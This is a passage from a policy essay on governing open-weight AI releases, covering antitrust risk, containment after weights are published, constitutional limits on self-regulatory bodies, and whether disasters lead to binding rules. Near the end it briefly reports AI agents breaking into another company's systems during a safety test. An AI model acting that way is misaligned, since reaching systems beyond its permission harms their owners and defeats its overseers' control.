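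Whatever the penalty, the underlying agreement to withhold weights also carries some legal risk. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a proposed class action that four subscribers filed in September, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and object only to their agreeing to do so. A release agreement is much narrower than a general slowdown, but competitors would still be deciding together what not to offer. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said his company would not wait for one.

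AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to a Law360 headline. Most of the antitrust specialists who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and several wanted guidance from the agencies instead. One argued that the law may not let courts weigh safety against lost competition, citing a Supreme Court decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had defended a ban on competitive bidding partly by appealing to public safety. Another contributor thought that a standard-setting organization could deal with safety under existing law.

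The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A letter would help a body such as SAFA, but it would not stop subscribers or an expelled developer from suing. A successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses. If wrongful expulsion cost a developer $500 million, the body and its members could owe $1.5 billion, which may make them hesitate to expel anyone. Unless Congress grants an exemption, the safest sanctions are probably moderate ones that members have accepted in advance, based on a published test and imposed after a fair hearing.

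### After the weights are out

No penalty can bring back published weights, so containment can only limit how far they spread and how much damage they do.

The first hours after a release matter most. If 1,000 people an hour download a model and hosts remove it after six hours, there are about 6,000 copies, and any one of them is enough to put the model back online. A leak is sometimes easier to contain. If a misdirected link reached twelve known researchers and the developer noticed within an hour, it could ask all twelve to delete the files, with some chance of success. Developers should therefore keep download records, and the body should agree in advance with the main hosts on whom to call. Hosts could use the hashes from the approval process to find exact copies.

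After a wide release, the work shifts to protecting the people misusers might attack. If the model is good at hacking, closed developers can use their own models to find vulnerabilities in widely used software and help its makers fix them. If the danger is biological, companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers more strictly, and health agencies can watch for unusual outbreaks. The body could send these groups the detailed test results that it would not want to publish.

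This requires faster communication than the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary exchanges were designed for. The Forum separates information sharing from incident reporting, which usually goes to the authorities afterwards, and from incident response, in which the parties contain and repair the damage as it happens. A May issue brief (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) also called for clearer protections for companies that share information. Those protections matter most in the week when companies need to communicate quickly, because a developer that expects a billion-dollar penalty will have its lawyers read every message before it goes out.

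The developer in breach also knows the model best. It can tell defenders which attacks the model is good at, supply its test records, and hold back the improved versions and fine-tuning tools that would make the published weights more dangerous. The body should reward this help with a lower penalty. If it might forgive a fifth of the penalty, it has to start at about $1.4 billion to keep the $1.1 billion needed to deter the breach. It should also put off expelling the developer until the emergency is over, because it will need help from the engineers who trained the model.

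## Government supervision and its constitutional limits

Congress could make the body's refusals and fines binding on developers that never agreed to them. But the US Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give a private organization, and courts disagree about how those limits apply to one that both writes rules and punishes people.

### Two coal cases

In 1935 Congress let coal companies regulate one another. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half of its miners, every other producer had to follow that limit. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the companies setting the limit could have interests opposed to those of their competitors.

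The Court upheld Congress's next attempt in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). Under the new law, boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. As the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) explains, the Court allowed this because the boards were subordinate to the commission, which made the final decision on prices. The resulting rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, lets a private body help regulate others only if a government agency keeps real control over it.

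If eight closed developers could vote for a release threshold that immediately bound Meta, the arrangement would be close to the one in *Carter Coal*. It would be close to the one in *Adkins* if the eight could only propose the threshold and an agency could rewrite it before it bound anyone.

The Court applied the same reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a nonprofit company that helps the Federal Communications Commission run a subsidy programme. The company must follow the Commission's rules, and anyone it harms can ask the Commission to decide the matter afresh. But helping to run a subsidy programme is very different from forbidding a company to release its product.

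### The broker that FINRA tried to expel

FINRA sanctioned Alpine Securities in 2022 and ordered it to stop certain practices. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA was unconstitutional. While the case was pending, FINRA concluded that Alpine had disobeyed the order and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it. An expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it.

In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found that letting FINRA expel a firm before SEC review probably violated the private nondelegation doctrine. FINRA could still hold the proceeding, but according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024), the court barred it from enforcing any order expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the order. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* points out that expulsion is especially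 harsh for a firm, because a person barred from the industry can do other work during an appeal, while a company set up to trade securities cannot.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case against FINRA in June 2025. The Justice Department had advised against taking it, partly because Alpine had already won on its nondelegation argument, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). In April 2026 a district judge dismissed the rest of Alpine's suit. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that she ruled for FINRA on seven of eight counts and found that she had no jurisdiction over the last. Alpine said it would appeal.

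The 2024 decision is a preliminary ruling about one severe penalty, expulsion. A court might treat a refusal to let a developer publish weights more leniently, because the developer could keep selling the model as a service in the meantime. A start-up with no service to sell would have a better argument that the refusal was as severe as expulsion.

### The horseracing cases

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority is a private body that writes and enforces national rules on doping and racetrack safety. In 2020, Congress modelled it on the securities system and had the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversee it. At first, the FTC could not reject a rule just because it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC said it had no power to second-guess the Authority's choices.

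In November 2022, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this gave the Authority too much power. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC change or cancel the Authority's rules. Since then, all three appeals courts that have considered the rulemaking system have upheld it.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority's enforcement powers are constitutional. The Sixth Circuit upheld them because the FTC can write rules for investigations and review every penalty afresh. The Eighth Circuit agreed in 2024, but the Fifth Circuit ruled the other way that year. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three decisions and told the courts to reconsider them in light of *Consumers' Research*. The Sixth Circuit upheld the powers again in December, and the Fifth Circuit ruled against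 them again on 11 June 2026. Duncan (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that the Authority could search, subpoena and fine people "all without the FTC's say-so".

The Fifth Circuit put its decision on hold, so the Authority kept operating in most of its territory, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026). In August the federal government and the Authority both asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling.

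The Justice Department defends after-the-fact review with the example of a rule on how often a jockey may strike a horse. If the Authority punishes a jockey after watching a video of the race, the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself. Reviewing a model is much harder, because an agency would need its own testers and computers to check whether the model solved 27% or 33% of a set of hacking tasks. Otherwise, it would have to accept the private body's result.

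The Fifth Circuit also explained why FINRA might pass where the Authority failed. The SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, cancel its registration and remove its directors, whereas the FTC has no such powers over the Authority. An AI statute could give its agency all three powers. But under Thomas's plan only the SRO's board could remove its members, so the agency would lack one of the controls that make FINRA easier to defend. A reasonable compromise would let the agency remove a board member only for a serious failure of duty, subject to court review.

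### Private body or part of the government?

Morgan (2026) raises a broader objection in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, written for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group. Morgan argues that FINRA exercises executive power because it enforces federal law. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president appoints officers who exercise such power with the Senate's consent, but Congress may let the president alone, a court or a department head appoint lesser officers. Nobody appointed FINRA's officers in any of these ways. Morgan reasons that if FINRA is unconstitutional, a copy of it for AI would be too.

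Alpine combined the nondelegation and appointments objections, arguing that FINRA needs more supervision if it is private and properly appointed officers if it is part of the government.

Thomas's design mainly addresses the need for supervision. The agency would approve every rule, could enforce the rules directly against members, and would hear appeals before they went to a federal court. He doesn't discuss the Appointments Clause, but recent rulings favour him. The judge in Alpine's case held that FINRA is private, and the Fifth Circuit held the same about the horseracing Authority. The Fifth Circuit relied on a 1995 case in which the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government because Congress had created it to serve public aims and the government had permanent power to appoint most of its board.

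A carelessly designed AI body could fail that test. Under Thomas's plan, the agency could veto governors but not choose them, which should keep the body private. Having the statute name the first independent governors is riskier, though it would happen only once. Giving the president a standing right to fill most seats would almost certainly make the body governmental.

### Which decisions the agency has to make first

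The safest way to divide powers is by how much each decision can affect a company that objects to it. The table gives a cautious reading of the cases because the Supreme Court has not settled most of these questions.

| Decision | Can the body act before the agency does? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing voluntary tests | Yes | Nobody has to follow them |
| Setting or lowering the release threshold | No | The agency must control binding rules |
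| Demanding documents or access to a model | Disputed | The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree |
| Refusing a release | Probably not | It can keep a product off the market |
| Fining a developer | Safer to wait | The Fifth Circuit objects to fines that come before review |
| Expelling a developer | No, if membership is compulsory | The Alpine ruling |

NERC's fines already follow this pattern, since FERC has time to step in before they take effect. If an emergency cut in the threshold took effect on filing, as some FINRA rules do, it would be more open to challenge, so the agency would have to approve the cut first, perhaps within a day.

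Refusals raise the constitutional concern because they restrict the developer. For safety, reviewing approvals is more important, because nobody can reverse them. The agency would therefore have to review both.

Frazier (2026) argues in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* that this need for review undermines the case for an SRO. Self-regulation is supposed to be fast and expert, but each added approval and appeal makes it more like an ordinary agency. He points to FINRA, over which the SEC gradually took more control. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), an article on his longer paper, quotes another argument for independence, that other countries may trust independent tests more than those run solely by the US government. Heavy federal supervision would weaken that advantage too.

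Frazier would divide the work among several private bodies. One for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set the capability thresholds and a minimum standard for tests. The private bodies could test and audit, but an agency would either make any decision to block a model or promptly review it before it took effect.

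Frazier's division between testing and coercion is sound, and a release agreement should adopt it. Having several bodies is less attractive for weights, because a developer publishes one file that may be dangerous in several ways, and somebody still has to combine the results into a single decision. Frazier also suggests that Congress decide whether a developer may deploy a model with interim safeguards during an appeal. That could work for a hosted service, but users could strip the safeguards from published weights before the appeal began.

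### Stopping an upload on Wednesday

Suppose a developer announces on Monday that it will publish a model's weights on Wednesday without approval. The self-regulatory body tests the model overnight and finds it well above the threshold. If the body's refusal binds only after a 30-day agency review, the weights will have been public for four weeks when it takes effect.

Congress could avoid the problem by making it illegal to publish the weights of any covered model until the agency has approved the release. The body's test result would then be a recommendation to the agency. Nobody would need to issue an urgent order to stop Wednesday's upload, because it would already be illegal.

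For models the law did not clearly cover, the agency would need an official who could issue a temporary order within hours, using the body's evidence. The agency could also ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order. The judge can issue one without hearing the other side, normally for up to 14 days, and the developer would get a hearing during that time. A developer determined to publish could still ignore either order, but the case against it would then be much simpler.

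### Fines and juries

The SEC fined hedge fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before one of its own judges. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Seventh Amendment entitled him to a jury trial in federal court because the SEC's claim resembled a common-law fraud suit and the fine was meant to punish him.

The Court did not overrule a 1977 decision that lets an agency fine employers under workplace-safety rules without a jury. A limit on publishing weights is more like those rules than like fraud, because a new statute would create the duty. But a developer accused of faking its test results could probably demand a jury. It is unclear how this applies to a private body. The district judge could not decide Alpine's jury claim, which has to go directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge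 to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).

Jury trials would delay fines, and a delayed fine has to be larger to deter the same breach. *Jarkesy* is much less of an obstacle to orders blocking a release, because they don't demand money.

### Are weights speech?

Requiring approval before publication also raises a free-speech problem. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a weapon under its export rules. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed a licence. He sued. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him, two to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, with no firm deadline and too little review by courts.

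Opponents of a release threshold can make the same argument about weights, but the ruling is weaker support than its fame suggests, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case and the government relaxed its rules before the court decided again. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. That court accepted that code is speech but found that the government was regulating what the program did rather than what it expressed.

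Weights seem less like speech than source code does. A programmer can read a few pages of code and learn the author's method, whereas nobody can read nearly 3 trillion numbers that way. Researchers do learn from published weights, though, and a court could give that some protection.

The argument that a rule regulates function rather than speech is strongest for hacking, because a model that breaks into a network is acting, whatever text it produces along the way. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, where much of the danger lies in what the model explains to a novice. A court might treat a threshold for biological weapons as a rule about content and apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and to restrict no more speech than necessary. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling reason, so the dispute would be over whether the rule was narrow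 enough. The government would have a much stronger case with a precise test than with a ban on "dangerous" weights.

Delay is another difficulty. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and ensure that the exhibitor got a prompt court ruling. If judges applied those standards to weights, the body could not block a release simply by missing its deadline. At that point, the agency would have to approve the release or defend its refusal in court.

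### Who should supervise

The supervising agency can no longer be independent of the president in the way the SEC was supposed to be. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the president may remove FTC commissioners without cause. The ruling probably applies to most similar commissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court upheld protections for the Federal Reserve's governors in a separate case that day.

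| Supervisor | Expertise | Legal authority | Political control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Decades of supervising SROs, but little ability to test models | Broad over securities bodies; would need a new law for AI | The president can probably remove commissioners at will |
| Commerce Department, through CAISI | Already tests frontier models | Can impose export controls, but CAISI cannot regulate developers | The president can remove the secretary at will |
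| New agency | Would have to hire everyone | Whatever Congress gave it | Probably the same as the SEC |

Thomas prefers the Commerce Department as the supervisor. He would move CAISI's testing of frontier models out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate, and build the supervisor around that testing. He worries that the SEC lacks staff with the security clearances needed for cyber and biological tests, and that a new agency could take years to set up. In the Washington Examiner, Hoefer also suggests Commerce, and would require Congress to vote again on any compulsory scheme after five years.

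The best argument for having Commerce supervise the private body is that CAISI's testers could check its results, which would make courts more likely to accept the department's control. But Commerce exists largely to promote American business, so a secretary who wanted American open models to spread abroad would have a reason to raise the threshold.

Thomas argues, only partly convincingly, that the SRO's board would provide the independence that agencies have lost, since the president could not remove its members. The nondelegation cases require the agency to make the final decision, and *Slaughter* gives the president control of the agency. The board could protect its testers from political pressure and publish results that embarrassed the White House, but it could not stop a president from having its threshold rewritten. Gadinis objects to an AI agency for this reason, and notes that President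 Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Congress could make political interference harder by requiring a minimum number of commissioners, or a supermajority, before a commission can act, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. For weights, Congress could require a supermajority to raise the threshold but let a single official block a release briefly in an emergency. That would favour caution, and developers would have good reason to complain if officials used the emergency power often. A supermajority rule would also require a commission, which is an argument for creating a new agency, though that would be slower.

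### Doing without the government

A purely contractual body avoids the nondelegation problem because its power comes from its members' consent, not the government. *Between Contract and Command* distinguishes the authority that brokers accept when they apply to join FINRA from quasi-governmental powers such as expulsion from the industry. Because the First Amendment protects speech from the government, it would not normally restrict a private promise to withhold weights, though it could if officials threatened companies into making the promise.

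SAFA could therefore begin this way without waiting for Congress or the Supreme Court, but it could not compel anyone to join and would still be subject to antitrust law.

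## Whether a disaster would make release standards mandatory

Only Congress can bind American developers that refuse to join SAFA, and by autumn 2026 it had passed no law to do so. A disaster might change that, as the 2003 blackout did for the power grid. But it would lead to binding release standards only through a chain of events:

1. A disaster happens.
2. Investigators trace it to published weights.
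3. The public blames the lack of rules, and not just the attacker.
4. Lawmakers have a text ready and the votes to pass it.
5. The text sets a standard for releasing weights instead of doing something else.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the last four steps has a 60% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. A disaster would then produce binding release standards only about 13% of the time.

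### Why many disasters change little

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis that pushes a problem onto the government's agenda. In 1997, Thomas Birkland narrowed the definition to events that are sudden and fairly rare, that harm or threaten to harm a particular place or group, and that officials and the public learn of at almost the same time. He calls them "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get.

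*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), an article on COVID-19 that Birkland co-wrote, reviews the later research. It reports that many disasters bring a burst of news coverage without much change in policy. A single event is seldom enough, and change more often comes after several events have exposed the same problem. The opportunity for change lasts only while the public and the press pay attention. The power grid fits this pattern, since Congress made the standards mandatory only after the fifth large cascading blackout in four decades.

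Attention can also rise without producing a law. School shootings in the United States get enormous coverage, but each side of the gun debate uses it to promote its own account of the problem. Open weights could easily become a similar dispute, with one side blaming the developer and the other arguing that defenders needed better open models.

A law passed in response to a disaster may do nothing to prevent the next one. DeLeo and colleagues found that the eleven laws Congress enacted in response to COVID-19 between March and August 2020 dealt with the immediate effects, through measures such as loans, testing and sick pay. Congress did pass some preparedness measures in December 2022. After an AI disaster, Congress would probably also begin by funding aid for victims and repairs to computer systems.

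The type of harm also matters. An attack that shut down a city's hospitals in one night would fit Birkland's definition, but a gradual rise in fraud and break-ins by people using downloaded models would not, even if it did more harm in total.

### Thalidomide and a bill that was losing momentum

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the US drug industry in 1959, mainly about high prices and patents. His bill lacked support in the Senate, according to *Orphans in the Market*.

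Meanwhile, the William S. Merrell Company had applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in more than 40 countries. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve it because the company had too little evidence that the drug was safe. In late 1961, doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which eventually affected more than 10,000 babies.

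According to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, Kefauver alerted the press in July 1962 to revive his bill. Americans learned that a drug company had already given doctors more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets for what it called trials, and that about 20,000 patients had taken them. Congress passed the bill on 10 October. The FDA identified 17 American cases of birth defects, so the United States narrowly escaped a disaster on the scale seen abroad.

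The 1962 law came largely from the debate already under way. In 1938, after an untested medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress had required companies to show that new drugs were safe. The 1962 law mainly added a requirement to show that they work, although thalidomide's problem was safety. It also ended the rule that an application took effect after 60 days if the FDA did nothing, as FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* explains. The law left out Kefauver's price controls. Whoever drafts a bill before a disaster can therefore strongly influence the law that follows, but may have to give up the part that the industry most dislikes.

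Thalidomide had been on general sale in Britain, but Parliament did not pass the Medicines Act until 1968, and it took effect in 1971, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*. For much of the time between the thalidomide disaster and the Act taking effect, drug makers voluntarily promised to follow a safety committee's advice before marketing new medicines. This pre-clearance agreement worked without a statute, but its members needed doctors to be willing to prescribe their products.

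### Deepwater Horizon and a weaker safety body

In April 2010, a well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and spilling more than four million barrels of oil. In January 2011, the co-chairs of the presidential commission on the spill asked Congress for an independent safety agency and a much higher limit on companies' liability, which was normally capped at $75 million (Graham and Reilly, 2011, *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*).

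They also wanted the industry to create a safety institute like INPO, with its own inspectors. It had to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobbying group, which had a record of opposing stricter safety rules.

Two months later, API set up the Center for Offshore Safety as an internal unit. API approves the centre's board members, charter and annual plans. A 2016 National Academies report still called for an independent organization that companies in the Gulf would have to join. The centre's director replied, "We'd love for everybody to be a member", in Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*. By March 2021 the centre had 18 members, including 11 of about 60 companies operating offshore and 3 of 17 drilling contractors, according to *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after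 Major Accidents* (2023).

Congress did less than the industry. The House passed a drilling-safety bill in 2010, but the Senate never took it up, HuffPost reports. Two years after the spill, former members of the commission gave the industry a C+ and Congress a D for passing no legislation in response, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress falls short on oil spill safety, panel says* (2012). Later that year Congress directed most of the pollution fines to restoring the Gulf, which helped repair the damage but did not make drilling safer. By contrast, both chambers had unanimously supported the Oil Pollution Act after the 1989 Exxon Valdez tanker spill, a former commissioner notes in NRDC's *Oil Spill Commission's Recommendations*.

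Federal regulators did issue one binding rule quickly, in October 2010, six months after the blowout. Its core was API's voluntary standard for managing safety. Regulators had first tried to require offshore companies to adopt formal safety management systems in 1991, but API persuaded them to wait while it wrote the standard, which it published in 1993. API opposed a compulsory version again in the 2000s. The regulator could issue the 2010 rule because the standard was already written and it already had the legal authority.

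The regulator began requiring independent audits in 2013 and gave the centre a formal role in them. *Organizational Responses* argues that API gained influence from the crisis, as both a writer of rules and a supervisor. An AI trade group could gain from a disaster in the same way, especially if the government had too few experts to do the work itself.

### Equifax and the laws that did not come

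In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of nearly 150 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, according to GAO's *Data Protection* (2018). *The Equifax Data Breach*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes proposals that soon followed, including free credit freezes, stricter security requirements and a single national law on notifying victims. The Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee said it was "long past time" for federal security standards.

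Axios' *After Equifax's mega-breach, nothing changed* (2018) reports that a year later Congress had not passed the security and notification laws. It had made credit freezes free, which helped consumers but did not require companies to protect data better. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle government claims under existing laws, and Congress did not follow with a general data-security law.

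The Equifax breach was large and sudden, but its harm was hard to see because most victims could not tell whether a criminal had used their data, or whether that data had come from Equifax. Lawmakers had also argued for years about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. The AI bills of 2026 raise the same dispute, and a disaster would not resolve it.

### What differed between the cases

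| Proposed change | Text ready beforehand? | Who had to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | Yes, a bill | Congress | Law within a year of the first warnings |
| British drug approval | Officials had begun discussing reform | Parliament | Law in 1968, in force in 1971 |
| Safety management on oil rigs | Yes, a voluntary standard | An agency with existing powers | Binding rule in six months |
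| Independent offshore safety institute | A model, INPO, but no organization | The oil industry | A unit inside the lobbying group |
| New drilling-safety law | A House bill within months | Congress | No law |
| National data-security law | Several competing proposals | Congress | No general law |

Having a text ready seems to help, but the drilling bill shows that it is not enough. The quickest change came from an agency that could act without Congress.

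These cases were chosen for their different outcomes, so they cannot show how often disasters lead to laws. A list of famous safety laws would be even more misleading. If every law followed a disaster but only one disaster in ten led to a law, a historian who studied only the laws would find a disaster behind each one and miss the 90% of disasters that led to none. The same bias affects the evidence from the bodies that industries founded after Three Mile Island and Bhopal, because people remember those accidents partly for what came afterwards.

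### How governments responded to the alarms of 2026

In the spring, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at hacking, and that decision alarmed people before any known disaster. Under the government's June executive order, testing models' cyber abilities was voluntary.

On 12 June the government also used compulsion, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls 18 days later, after a review of the national security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export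 restrictions* (2026). Thomas thinks neither the government nor the companies were happy with this way of regulating.

The controls show that a government can stop a hosted model within days without a new statute. They did not establish a lasting test for the next model, and they worked only because Anthropic could switch the models off.

The intrusion into Hugging Face was the most serious of these incidents, because OpenAI's agents got into another company's systems during a safety test. 李佳 reports that it made the talks about SAFA more urgent. By 9 September an Anthropic researcher had resigned over fears of AI getting out of control, according to a headline linked from the same article. A resignation can draw attention to a danger, but it is a weak focusing event by Birkland's definition because it injures nobody.

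*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) recounts how President Trump warned developers in September against slowing down, invoking the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power". The Federal Trade Commission had quietly begun investigating possible harms to consumers, and its chairman revealed the inquiry the morning after the companies signed the September accord. Austin suspects that officials could use the threat of enforcement to discourage companies from slowing down. An administration that opposes slowing down might respond to a disaster by demanding better defences and faster progress rather than mandatory release standards.

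None of these responses set a binding release standard, but the incidents are a weak test of what would happen after a disaster with open models, because all of them involved closed models and none caused mass harm. The autumn attack on South Korean financial institutions, in which the attacker's hacking tool ran on a DeepSeek model, is a closer comparison. When the chairs of the two House committees cited it in November, they recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, which would restrict who uses the weights in the United States but not who may publish them.

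### Tracing a disaster to a download

If someone misuses a hosted model, the developer may have a record of the account and the requests, but it has no such record when someone runs downloaded weights on a private computer. Investigators would then have to seize the computer or find traces of the model in the attacker's tools. The file hashes from an approval process would identify an exact copy, but not one the attacker had fine-tuned.

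A biological attack would be harder to trace to a model. Even if police found a model on the attacker's laptop, they would need to show that it had supplied something the attacker could not have learned from books or a search engine. Opponents of a release standard would say it had not, and investigators might be unable to settle the question. By the time a commission reported, a year or more later, the public could have lost interest.

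If an attack used a Chinese developer's model, many Americans would blame China before they blamed the lack of an American release threshold. American developers that already keep their weights closed could correctly say that such a threshold would not have prevented the attack. The US government would be more likely to respond with sanctions, bans on Chinese models and pressure on Beijing than with a release standard. A disaster caused by an American company's published weights would make a much stronger case for an American standard.

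No law would remove the existing copies of the weights either. After the thalidomide warnings, the FDA ran a nationwide programme to recover the tablets, and nobody could make more from the ones that were left. Published weights can be copied indefinitely, so a release standard would protect people only from later models. Opponents would say it came too late. But attackers could go on using the same weights, and a second or third attack might persuade Congress where the first had not, though more people would have been harmed by then. That would fit the research on accumulated experience.

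### What lawmakers might choose instead

The public might want more than a release standard. Polls that Austin cited in October 2026 found that 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. In another poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". These questions were not specifically about open weights, and support for a rule often falls when people hear its drawbacks. But support for regulation was already high without a disaster, so public opinion is probably not the main obstacle.

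Emergency orders would probably come first, because the June controls give officials a recent example to follow. An order could stop a developer from uploading its weights. It would be much less useful after the upload, and US export rules generally exempt information that is already public.

**A ban on publishing powerful weights** would be simple to explain and quick to draft, but it could be far too broad. If Congress used training compute as the test because no better one was ready, the ban might cover many harmless models and miss a smaller dangerous one. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and companies that had built products on open models would fight it.

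**Direct licensing** would have a government agency approve each release. The 1962 drug law took this route, since the FDA already existed and one of its reviewers had just become a national heroine. Licensing would avoid the constitutional problems of private enforcement, but it would need an agency with enough technical staff, and fear of another disaster could make that agency very cautious. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the 1962 law and 15.7 a year in the decade after it. The FDA later found about a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 ineffective, so some of the missing drugs would have been useless, but patients may also have gone without some good ones.

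Another voluntary pledge is the easiest choice after a small incident, because it needs no votes and everyone can sign it within days. It would be harder to defend after mass deaths, particularly if the developer responsible had signed the previous pledge.

A crisis can also lead to supervised self-regulation. During the Depression, two senators urged Franklin Roosevelt to more or less nationalize the banks. In *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, Gruver (2026) praises Roosevelt for choosing self-regulatory organizations for the securities markets instead. Gruver, a retired Goldman Sachs partner, leaves out much of the direct regulation that came with them, including federal deposit insurance. By then, the stock exchanges also had decades of experience governing their members.

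The attacks of 11 September 2001 had the opposite effect on private enforcement. Airlines had hired private companies to screen passengers, and within ten weeks Congress gave the job to a new federal agency. A disaster involving weights that SAFA had approved could cause the same loss of trust and would give lawmakers good reason to replace it. If the weights instead came from a developer that had refused to join, SAFA could readily argue for making membership compulsory.

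### Preparing before a disaster

The most useful preparation would be to give an agency the legal authority to adopt release standards before anyone urgently needs them. The offshore regulator could act in six months because it already had similar authority. CAISI does not, and Commerce's export powers are a poor substitute. Congress might find it easier to pass a narrow law now, letting the agency make a tested industry standard binding after public comment, than to agree on the standard itself. Developers would still oppose the law if they expected the agency to use that power.

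Before a disaster, SAFA or another body could write a release threshold and apply it to real models. Officials would then have a working test, a record of its mistakes and trained staff, and would not have to choose between a compute limit and a total ban. Thomas also wants to settle the design "before a crisis forces something worse". The body should be separate from the companies' lobbying groups from the start, because API's example shows how readily an existing association can take over the job.

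Drafters should keep the bill narrow. Kefauver's bill passed without its price controls, while the grid-reliability provisions took two years to pass after the blackout, partly because of a dispute over a petrol additive. A release standard tied to children's safety, copyright and every state AI law could be delayed in the same way. Supporters would also have to reintroduce the bill in each new Congress and keep enough members familiar with it to act quickly.

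Investigators need to be prepared before a disaster happens. The government could decide in advance who would lead an inquiry, give that team access to seized computers, and keep copies of major open models in a secure laboratory so that investigators could compare them with whatever an attacker had used. The team should publish a first finding within weeks, marked as provisional, because Congress might have lost interest by the time a complete report came out two years later.

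In the example at the start, suppose this work raised three probabilities from 60% to 80% each: that the model is traced, that a text passes, and that the text covers weight releases. The chance that a disaster led to binding release standards would rise from 13% to about 31%. Most disasters would still not lead to such standards, and at least one dangerous set of weights would already be public by the time a disaster happened.
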